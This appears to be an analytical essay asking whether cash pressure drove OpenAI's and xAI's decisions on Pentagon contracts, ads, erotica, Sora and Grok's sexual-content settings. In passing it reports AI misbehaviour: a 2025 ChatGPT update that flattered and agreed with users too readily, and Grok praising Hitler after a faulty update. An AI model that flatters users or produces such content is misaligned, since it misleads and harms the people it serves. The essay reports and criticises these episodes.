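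The contract is the weakest of the three. It bars the models from independently directing weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law or policy requires human control, the clause does not apply. The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval.

The original text on surveillance required intelligence work involving "private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, and with several intelligence laws and orders. It also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".

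Critics objected that these terms mostly commit the Pentagon to rules it already has to follow. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who works on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, accused the company of agreeing to all lawful uses and then adding "window dressing". Bloomberg noted that Altman's promise of "human responsibility for the use of force" closely matched existing Pentagon policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not ban autonomous weapons.

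OpenAI replied that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the limits would still apply if the government later weakened the laws and policies. Charles Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, partly agreed. He said the published text seemed to hold the Pentagon to current interpretations of surveillance law but didn't require it to keep its current policy on autonomous weapons. The contract cites one weapons directive by its date, January 2023, but that citation covers testing, and the clause on human control has no date. Bullock added that nobody could judge the protections without the full contract, which OpenAI says it can't publish because the system is classified.

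OpenAI runs the models in its own cloud with a "safety stack", a set of filters and other controls that can block a request even if it is legal. Altman told staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, safety researchers monitor it, and the company can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms.

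Running the models only in the cloud also makes them harder to use in weapons. A drone that fights without a person in control usually needs its software on board, because an enemy can jam its connection. OpenAI argues that the cloud-only restriction rules out fully autonomous weapons. Bloomberg noted, however, that a cloud network can also run automated decision systems, although it is easier to cut off if something goes wrong.

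All of this depends on OpenAI keeping its filters strict, and outsiders can't check whether it does. The theory of reputation predicts that a company under financial pressure will be tempted to let standards slip when outsiders can't check them. Staff with clearances may notice violations, but their power is limited. On 3 March Altman told employees that OpenAI has no say in the military's operational decisions, according to TechCentral.ie's *CEO admits new deal with Dept of Defence was rushed* (2026).

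### The amendments

The first contract had a large gap. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) explained that it was doubtful whether "private information" included the location records, browsing histories and financial details that agencies buy from commercial brokers, even though AI can combine them into a picture of someone's life. When users on X asked about this over the weekend, Mulligan answered that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets".

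By Monday 2 March, Altman had gone back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework OpenAI's deal, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman wrote to staff that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The new wording prohibits the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second clause also prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a further change to the contract. When Axios reported the new terms, the two sides had agreed on them but not yet signed.

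In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), Bullock called the change "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. The new terms also restrict some surveillance that may well be legal, which weakens the objection that the contract only restates the law. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for dispute if an operation aimed at foreigners also collects information about Americans. These clauses do not protect foreigners. OpenAI's leaders told staff before the deal that foreign surveillance had been their most difficult concern.

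Poulson pointed out that OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command was active when the company said that the NSA would not use its services. The contract does not contradict that statement, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But the two organizations are less separate than this suggests, since General Nakasone led both at the same time.

### The contract papers released in September 2026

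The Intercept sued the government under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages on the 2025 awards and their later amendments. The documents describe much closer cooperation than the companies' announcements did, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

All four labs agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The contracts also mention refining models for "autonomous systems". In its June 2025 announcement, OpenAI had instead talked about paperwork and health care.

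The labs also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models and take part in tabletop exercises, in which officials and engineers act out possible crises. In return they could receive briefings on military operations and threats. Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products.

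OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 added that its engineers could work in "warfighting support settings", including the military's combatant commands. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which officials blacked out completely. The released papers on Google and xAI have no such section, but those companies' classified-network agreements, which The Intercept was still waiting for, may contain one.

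The most disputed page is from a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003. It required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003. The Intercept described the clause in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* and asked both sides to explain it.

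OpenAI denied ever agreeing to this language. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the page appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract did not include it.

The government changed its account several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested the page might be a draft but couldn't explain why the government had released it. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one, but didn't give a date.

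Both accounts have some support. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, none of the released papers is marked as a draft, and the government's lawyer at first confirmed that the disputed one was final. But officials do release the wrong files by mistake, and OpenAI would be taking a considerable risk by lying, because its denial is specific enough that the correct document could prove it false. A Pentagon spokesperson later said that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier contract contained it. Officials blacked out all the text under the same heading in the February agreement. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but that gives it no obvious reason to misreport what the government's lawyer said.

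The wording matters because OpenAI's strongest answer to its critics is that its models can refuse lawful requests. A promise of minimal refusals would have removed much of that protection. OpenAI wrote in February that it would not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models. But a military model that refuses less often than ChatGPT isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, an ordinary chatbot may refuse a harmless question about defusing a bomb that a bomb disposal team would want answered.

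### Whether OpenAI needed the money

The table sets each step beside OpenAI's funding at the time.

| Date | Step | OpenAI's funding |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Drops the ban on military use | $13 billion from Microsoft up to then |
| December 2024 | Partnership with Anduril | $6.6 billion raised in October |
| June 2025 | Award worth up to $200 million | Raising up to $40 billion |
| 27 February 2026 | Classified-network agreement | $110 billion round announced the same day |
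| October–November 2026 | Discounts for governments; hires a former army secretary | Struggling to raise $20 billion, with a reported $130 billion on its balance sheet |

A shortage of cash doesn't explain this record well. OpenAI agreed to the broadest terms on the day it announced its largest funding round, and the military contracts were tiny for a company of its size.

The classified-network agreement may have lost OpenAI money at first. The Information reported that many people uninstalled ChatGPT that weekend. Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month, so losing about 417,000 subscribers for a year, fewer than one in 2,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, would have cancelled out a year's $100 million from the Pentagon. An initial loss wouldn't settle OpenAI's motive, because Altman admitted to rushing the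 deal and may not have expected the reaction.

Hopes of future growth are a more plausible financial motive. Hays (2024) reported in *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* that AI companies felt pressure to show returns on their enormous investments. Erica Brescia, an investor at Redpoint Ventures, said that defence contracts bring "substantial" yearly sums and long-term opportunities for growth. An unnamed AI executive described the rush for military business as "a massive land grab", and a former Pentagon official said that companies want to expand such work once they start it.

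This is the best evidence from investors and executives that money mattered, but it concerns the industry as a whole, and none of them claimed to be describing OpenAI's own reasoning. There is no public sign of an OpenAI executive arguing for military work because the company needed revenue, as Hulio reportedly did at NSO. But NSO's internal arguments became public largely through lawsuits, so similar discussions at OpenAI could have stayed private.

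OpenAI's prices for governments also suggest that it is seeking growth. From October 2026 until the end of 2028, it is waiving its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month for American federal, state, local and tribal bodies and charging them half price for usage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access*. For an agency with 100,000 users, the waived fees alone come to $18 million a year. If OpenAI's gross margin were still 33%, as it was in 2025, usage normally priced at $1 would cost it 67 cents to provide and bring in 50 cents, though margins on government work may be better than that average. Still, these terms make more sense for a company that wants agencies to depend on its products than for one desperate for cash.

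In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as army secretary two months earlier, to advise on national security. Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a business professor at American University, who saw the appointment as part of an effort to "strengthen their business" with government agencies. OpenAI was finding it harder to raise money by then, but it had been recruiting former military officials since 2024, so the hire is poor evidence of a new need for cash.

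Military work could have helped OpenAI raise money. The $110 billion round can't have depended much on a contract that Altman announced the same day, since investors would have agreed their terms earlier. But OpenAI was also preparing for a stock market listing, which a strong position in government would help. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because OpenAI has been raising money almost continuously and nearly any decision it makes will fall close to a funding round.

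### OpenAI's own reasons

OpenAI says that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because its adversaries are adopting AI too. Altman told critics that it was terrifying to think of AI companies acting as if they had "more power than the government". Supporters of any-lawful-use clauses usually make the same argument. One OpenAI employee told KQ2 that many colleagues accept the need to support the government in its competition with China, but thought the company had rushed an important contract.

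Business Today's *OpenAI said yes where Anthropic said no* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had turned down earlier classified deals that Anthropic accepted. OpenAI said it did so because its safeguards were not ready. If that is true, it gave up military revenue while losing billions of dollars, which counts against the idea that a need for cash drove its decisions about military work. The claim comes only from OpenAI, though, and nobody has said what those deals were worth.

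OpenAI's stated reasons for working with the military also changed. In 2024 it presented its new policy as a clarification that would help with cyber defence. By 2026 it was arguing that the armed forces needed its best models. OpenAI made these arguments more strongly as its military business grew, so they are weak evidence that conviction came before the business. The change may still have been sincere, since Russia's war in Ukraine gave many in the technology industry a reason to change their minds.

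OpenAI's other reason was to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI industry. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and Altman publicly called the plan to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk "a very bad decision". Altman had little to gain commercially from defending a rival. The Pentagon still applied the label in March, and a federal judge overturned it in August.

The deal gave the Pentagon another supplier, which may have made it easier to punish Anthropic. Axios reported that officials had begun working with OpenAI on an alternative while their talks with Anthropic were failing. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Nolan that the labs had "let the administration play them off against one another as market competitors". Before the deal, 96 OpenAI employees had urged their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands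 on surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI leadership defends deal with Pentagon as employees wait in limbo*.

Competition therefore fits the events of that Friday better than a shortage of cash does. The government dropped OpenAI's rival, and within hours OpenAI had reached its agreement. xAI had already agreed to put its model on classified networks. The Pentagon signed more classified-network deals in May (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so other companies were ready to do the work if OpenAI refused.

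Government pressure probably also played a part. Altman said that officials had not threatened OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), but a threat was hardly necessary because OpenAI had just seen them try to cut off Anthropic. Kahn noted that the fight also raised the possibility that the government might nationalise a lab or force one to supply its technology. Altman called a good relationship with the government "critical" over the next couple of years. That relationship is worth far more than $200 million to a company that needs power for its data centres and plans to list its shares.

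With $110 billion in new funding, OpenAI could have afforded to refuse the contract or wait for better terms. It asked for stricter limits on surveillance only after its staff and customers objected, and the Pentagon agreed within three days of the original deal.

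## OpenAI's rules on advertising and adult content

OpenAI's rules for ordinary ChatGPT users are a better test of its financial motives than its military contracts, because more revenue is at stake and no government demanded that ChatGPT show advertisements or write erotica. OpenAI announced plans for both within three months. It went ahead with the advertisements but has put off the erotica.

### From "last resort" to launch

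Altman described ads as a "last resort" in 2024, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It ‘Last Resort’* (2024). He found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". Search Engine Land quotes him as saying he liked that people paid for ChatGPT and knew advertisers had not influenced its answers. He later praised Instagram's ads and thought OpenAI could probably devise "some cool ad product" that users would welcome.

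OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below ChatGPT's answers for adults who use the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. OpenAI matches each ad to the conversation and, if the user allows it, to their past chats. It promises that ads do not affect the answers and that advertisers cannot read conversations.

OpenAI was open about wanting revenue from ads. It wrote in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that running the free and cheap versions takes expensive infrastructure and that "ads help fund that work". Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that OpenAI needed to "create a strong business model" to bring AI to people who can't pay, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). No OpenAI executive has cited revenue so directly as a reason for military work.

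But OpenAI was not running out of cash when it began testing ads, so they were not a last resort in that sense. It announced its $110 billion funding round 18 days after the test began. However, the cash burn it expected for 2026 had tripled within a year. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) links Altman's reversal to a leaked projection of a $14 billion loss. That link is an inference from timing, but OpenAI's own statements make it plausible.

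Advertising would also make sense for a profitable company. About 1.1 billion of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users don't pay, and ads are the usual way to earn money from nonpaying users. Google, which has plenty of cash, shows ads in its AI search too. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads even though it was still burning cash. It had less potential ad revenue to give up because most of its revenue came from businesses and software developers. A lab's source of revenue may therefore be a better predictor of whether it sells ads than its cash burn is.

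### Which conversations can carry ads

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It also promised not to show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whose age its software estimated to be under 18. The age rule and the ban on political ads are still in force.

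In April, within three months of the launch, OpenAI stopped automatically blocking ads from conversations about medical, legal or financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026). It still bars ads where someone discusses their own or a relative's sensitive health condition, severe distress, serious money trouble or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. An ad could now appear with a general question about the price of dental implants, but should not appear in a conversation about a parent's cancer.

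OpenAI then accepted more advertisers. In July it clarified which health and financial companies it might approve in the United States, and the list now includes hospitals, cosmetic procedures, mortgages and personal loans. In August it began accepting ads from lawyers. Ads for alcohol, gambling, dating apps and sexual products remain banned.

Outside data can't show whether OpenAI keeps to these limits. SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking tools, tested thousands of commercial queries in July and saw ads on 28.7% of those about health care. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* points out that the queries were not personal health conversations, so the ads did not necessarily break any rule. The article also says that OpenAI's launch announcement still contained the original, broader promise.

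Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing ads and explained why in an essay for *The New York Times*. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and did not think ads were wrong in themselves. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but feared that later ones would not, because the revenue would give the company a strong incentive to override its own rules.

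The April change partly supports her prediction. OpenAI called it a "more precise approach", which is partly fair, because a ban on every medical topic also blocks ads beside harmless questions. But advertisers in health, law and finance also pay well for new customers. No public document connects the change to a revenue target, and OpenAI has not withdrawn its promises about independent answers and private conversations.

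### How much of the cash burn ads could cover

OpenAI's ad business reached a run rate of $1 billion in August 2026, less than 200 days after launch, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Friar later put it at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day at the end of November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the last figure may reflect a seasonal peak.

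The table compares each figure with the $45 billion that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. The forecast in the last row comes from projections for investors that Axios reported in April.

| Ad revenue | $ billion a year | Share of 2026 cash burn | Days of burn covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-rate, August 2026 | 1 | 2% | 8 |
| Run-rate before the holidays | 2 | 4% | 16 |
| Run-rate after Cyber Monday | 3 | 7% | 24 |
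| Forecast for 2027 | 11 | 24% | 89 |

At the latest rate, a full year of ad revenue would be 30 times the Pentagon's $100 million a year. The gap in profit is probably even wider, because OpenAI already pays for the computing that free users consume, so showing them an ad adds little cost.

OpenAI has actually earned much less from ads. If sales grew steadily between the dates of the reported figures and hold at an annual rate of $3 billion through December, ads will bring in roughly $900 million in 2026, enough to cover about a week of cash burn. Axios had reported a forecast of $2.5 billion for the year.

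The same projections put ad revenue at $100 billion in 2030 and $189 billion in total from 2027 through 2030. If it stayed at $3 billion a year, the four-year total would be $12 billion. OpenAI's cash burn forecasts presumably already include much of the projected growth, so ads growing as planned would not by themselves close its funding shortfall, and slower growth would widen it.

This gives OpenAI a strong reason to sell more ads quickly, and by October it was doing so. It had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. The Information also reported that OpenAI had hired people from Meta and cut its prices. OpenAI had begun struggling to raise money in September, so the timing fits a need for cash, but it fits the approaching holiday shopping season and a coming stock market listing equally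 well.

### The plan to allow erotica

Altman once cited sexual content as an example of growth that OpenAI was giving up. In August 2025, the interviewer Cleo Abram asked him to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning, and he answered that the company had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT.

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults". He said OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and could now relax the restrictions because it had reduced the most serious risks. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world".

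Some evidence suggests that Altman meant it. In May 2024, well before its forecasts of cash burn soared, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring whether to allow sexual material in suitable settings. Many adults also see nothing wrong with written erotica and don't want a software company to decide for them. Competition is another possible reason, since xAI's Grok already offered sexual content.

If allowing erotica had attracted one million extra subscribers at $20 a month, OpenAI's revenue would have risen by $240 million a year, more than the Pentagon could pay it over the whole two years of its 2025 award. But no public document shows an OpenAI executive arguing for erotica because the company needs the money, so a financial motive is an inference from the size of the market and Altman's earlier remark.

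Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, objected in *The New York Times* two weeks after the announcement. In 2021, he wrote, his team discovered that people were using a customer's text adventure game for sexual fantasies, some involving children. OpenAI responded by banning erotica. Before the company lifted the ban, Adler wanted it to publish evidence that it had dealt with the mental health risks. He also worried that competition was pushing it to move too fast.

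OpenAI's own advisers also opposed the plan. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2026 that members of the company's council on well-being had warned that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent and that children would find ways to access them. At one stage, OpenAI's age-estimation software was mistaking about 12% of minors for adults. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had dismissed a product policy executive who opposed the plan. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

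The launch of adult content in ChatGPT slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026. In March OpenAI postponed it again, saying it still believed in the principle but first had to work on improvements that mattered to more users. Later that month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. In September the feature still had no launch date and the existing restrictions on erotic content still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

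If investors did help to stop the feature, their influence was the opposite of what critics usually expect. In the decision rule above, Δp would be negative, so OpenAI's dependence on investors would be a reason to drop the feature. Advertising is another reason to drop it. OpenAI doesn't place ads beside sexual or erotic conversations, so a free user's erotic chats would use computing power without earning ad revenue.

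### The end of Sora

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, in September 2025. Users could put a real person's face and voice into a scene with that person's permission. Within weeks, users had made clips of copyrighted cartoon characters and disrespectful videos of dead public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. In November, Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw the app because of the danger of convincing fake videos.

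OpenAI tightened some of Sora's rules but kept the app open. Cost was a problem from the start, because making a video takes far more computing than writing a text reply. Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, called its economics "completely unsustainable" a month after the launch. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app, saying that demand for computing was growing and that it needed to focus. The closure also ended a deal in which Disney was to license its characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

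A shortage therefore ended a risky product that had survived safety objections, though computing was probably scarcer than cash. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Sora was losing about $1 million a day, about 1.5% of the burn OpenAI then expected for 2026, and the company had announced its $110 billion round only weeks earlier. Even a company with plenty of money can't get more computing quickly, and OpenAI could use the chips that were making videos to serve business customers who paid more.

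Scarcity can evidently lead a lab to offer less, but the lab drops the products that earn too little for the computing they use, regardless of how dangerous they are. A product with the same risks would have survived if it had been cheap to run and profitable. Written erotica uses far less computing than video, so cost alone would be much less likely to stop a lab from offering it.

### Growth targets and safety decisions

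Concerns about OpenAI's priorities predate its ads. Jan Leike, who had led its research on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike's account is valuable because he worked inside the company, but he described a general culture and did not tie it to a shortage of cash.

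In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had gone ahead because users who tried the new version liked it, even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It admitted that this decision was "the wrong call".

That October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the company faced severe competitive pressure and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to a *New York Times* investigation. Altman announced the erotica plan the same month. The goal makes a growth motive more likely, but the reporting does not show that anyone proposed erotica as a way to meet it. OpenAI had written in August that it did not judge ChatGPT by how much time people spent on it.

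In December 2026 OpenAI changed its main target from users to revenue. Its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the most important measure was now "time-discounted revenue", which gives less weight to expected sales the further in the future they are. He said all employees should consider how a project will affect revenue before they pursue it, and most projects should aim for results within a period such as six months, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's report of the memo.

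Brockman gave the planned stock market listing as the reason. He wanted staff to accept the financial discipline that a business needs, but to push back against any pressure that interfered with OpenAI's mission, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*. OpenAI will also keep making some long-term investments, such as using AI to develop drugs.

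The memo is strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders want revenue soon, and it suggests the reason is investors' expectations more than a lack of cash. It came too late to explain the ads or the erotica plan, and the published passages contain no instruction to loosen a safety rule. But discounting future money could still affect such decisions. At an illustrative rate of 20% a year (the reports don't give OpenAI's figure), losing $100 million in five years because users have stopped trusting ChatGPT would matter only as much as about $40 million earned now.

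## xAI: permissive consumer rules and government contracts

OpenAI has postponed erotica, but Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has offered sexual content since 2025. xAI burned more cash than OpenAI that year and earned far less. If a shortage of money loosens a lab's rules, the effect should be strong at xAI. In February 2026 xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, so its rules before and after the merger can also be compared.

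### Finances before the merger

xAI bought X, the social network once called Twitter, in March 2025. As a private company it published no accounts, though Bloomberg reported that June that it was burning more than $1 billion a month. Detailed figures came out only when SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 3 June, treats xAI and X as a single AI business. The figures below are in billions of dollars. The last row is an estimate, which subtracts capital spending from a measure of earnings that leaves out most non-cash costs.

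| | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Operating loss | 1.6 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Capital spending | 5.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Approximate cash burn | 5.3 | 14.0 | 8.3 |

The AI business burned about $14 billion in 2025, while OpenAI burned $8 billion on four times the revenue. This is partly because xAI builds its own data centres and pays for much of the equipment up front, while OpenAI rents most of its computing. The $14 billion estimate excludes interest, so the true burn was probably higher.

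xAI could still raise money easily. On 6 January 2026 it announced a $20 billion funding round, which would have lasted 17 months at the 2025 burn rate but only seven at the rate of early 2026. Its runway was short, but it was not financially constrained in the economists' sense, because investors kept paying.

### Companions and "Spicy" mode

xAI released animated companions for Grok in July 2025 and a "Spicy" setting for its image and video generator soon afterwards. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* describes a flirtatious female avatar that can strip on command and a chatbot with "sexy" and "unhinged" modes. Some xAI workers said they had come across AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

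Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider that a company faces more gray areas if it doesn't ban all unpleasant content. A filter that blocks all nudity only has to detect nudity, but one that allows some also has to determine whether the person shown is an adult, is real and has agreed to the picture.

The best evidence on why xAI accepted this problem comes from former employees. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* drew on interviews with more than half a dozen people who had worked at X and xAI. Two people said that Musk wanted Grok to be more popular and had repeatedly championed a new measure in meetings, "user active seconds", which recorded how long people spent talking to the chatbot. The newspaper reported that, as part of this push, xAI released the companions, loosened its limits on sexual material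 and ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks.

xAI also seems to have known that its staff would see disturbing material. It asked some employees to sign a waiver saying they were willing to work with sexual and violent content, according to The Independent, which summarised the investigation.

Two former employees told The Information that more than half of Grok's traffic involved adult content, including pornographic images, videos and role-play, Herald Business reported. Some users sent such requests to Grok's coding model, apparently because it cost less. If these accounts are right, a ban on adult content would have removed much of the activity that Musk was trying to increase. But any users who chose the coding model for its lower price were probably not very profitable.

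These accounts suggest that xAI was motivated more by growth than by a need for cash. Time spent chatting uses computing power whether or not the user pays, so a company running out of money would have watched subscriptions and costs more closely than seconds of use. But long sessions can impress investors, and xAI depended completely on investors.

### The images of real people

Around the start of 2026, users on X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok produced pictures of women, and sometimes children, in underwear or revealing bikinis, and put others in degrading or gruesome poses. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that one group of researchers estimated there were about 3 million sexualised images. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, which did not address the complaint about children shown in underwear.

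Software for making fake nudes already existed, but people had to look for it. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told The New York Times (2026) that no earlier tool had been so easy to use or so closely tied to a large platform.

On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the previous four days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images. The surge shows why xAI might have been slow to act, but the images may not have caused it, because American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and news of that size would have brought people to X anyway.

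xAI's first response was to limit Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. There is a more generous explanation, since a user who has given payment details is easier to trace. Later in January, xAI said it had added measures to block requests for sexualised images of real people. It also said it stopped users from generating such content in places where it was illegal.

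By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and members of the US Congress wanted Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. Authorities in Britain, Canada, Brazil and California opened investigations. In February Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees the AI business's handling of personal data in Europe, began a large inquiry that covers children's data. French authorities summoned Musk in April, but he did not appear.

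People sued xAI in California, saying Grok had been used to make sexual images of them. The city of Baltimore also sued xAI, along with X and SpaceX. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that regulators could shut its products out of some markets, "which has occurred in the past".

Government pressure explains why xAI's January restrictions were so narrow better than new money does. The restrictions came just after a large funding round, as the cash explanation would predict, but also after governments had begun to block the product. xAI changed little beyond what those governments were complaining about. It restricted sexual images of real people and kept Spicy mode. Hacking Team and Clearview had likewise given up the business that authorities objected to most and continued the rest.

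### What the permissive settings earned

Subscriptions to X and Grok brought in $365 million more in 2025 than in 2024. Even if every new subscriber had come for sexual content, which is very unlikely, the revenue from that content would have covered less than ten days of the AI business's cash burn. The $365 million increase was still more than three times the Pentagon's $100 million a year.

The possible costs were at least as large. By December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026). It is unclear how much of this relates to Grok, because the company faces other expensive cases, including a patent dispute in which a court has awarded $172 million against Twitter.

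In the first quarter of 2026, when the scandal was at its height, subscription revenue was $177 million higher than a year earlier, while advertising revenue was $100 million lower. SpaceX attributed the fall to rebuilding its advertising system, which briefly interrupted sales. Advertisers who disliked the images may also have left, but the accounts don't distinguish between the two possible causes.

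Fundraising was a larger financial motive. In November 2025 xAI granted Musk a pay award in twelve parts, each worth 1% of the company's valuation when it reached a set milestone. The milestones ran from $213 billion to $1.3 trillion. Musk would earn a part only if xAI also raised at least $2 billion from investors on the milestone date. The first part would have been worth about $2.1 billion, almost six times the year's increase in subscription revenue.

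In the decision rule above, this award would have given Musk a personal stake in Δp, the effect of a choice on the next funding round. If heavy use of Grok helped to attract investors, he had a reason to protect that use even if it earned nothing directly. But xAI granted the award months after releasing the companions and Spicy mode, so the award cannot be why the company introduced them and could only have discouraged later restrictions. Musk also owned a large part of xAI, so he would have gained from a higher valuation even without the award. SpaceX cancelled the award in March 2026, after the merger.

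### Grok in the US government

xAI was one of the four labs that received Pentagon awards in July 2025. Days earlier, Grok had praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update. In September Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the award in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, citing Grok's offensive and inaccurate answers.

That month the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced that any agency could use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. The deal would bring in almost no revenue, so xAI was apparently willing to lose money to get officials used to its product. OpenAI has since offered governments discounts that make sense for the same reason.

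In January 2026, while regulators were investigating the images, Hegseth said that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Axios reported in February that xAI had also agreed to let the military use Grok on classified networks for all lawful purposes. xAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" term before the Pentagon punished Anthropic for rejecting it.

Officials at several federal agencies had already raised concerns about Grok's safety and reliability, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. Warren wrote to Hegseth again in March to ask why the Pentagon had given Grok access to classified systems. If an update can make a chatbot praise Hitler overnight, a subtler fault could distort an intelligence summary without anyone noticing. The military may run a separate version of Grok that changes less often, which would reduce this risk, but the public cannot check whether it does.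 xAI did not answer questions from The Intercept about its Pentagon contract.

The award could not have done much for xAI's finances, since even the full $100 million a year would have covered less than three days of the AI business's burn in 2025. But by the time xAI accepted the classified terms, it belonged to SpaceX, which launches satellites for the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies. The government can end SpaceX's contracts "at its convenience", according to the company's prospectus, so a dispute over Grok could have put much more valuable work at risk. The merger therefore gave xAI a stronger commercial reason to agree, even though it also gave xAI access to more money.

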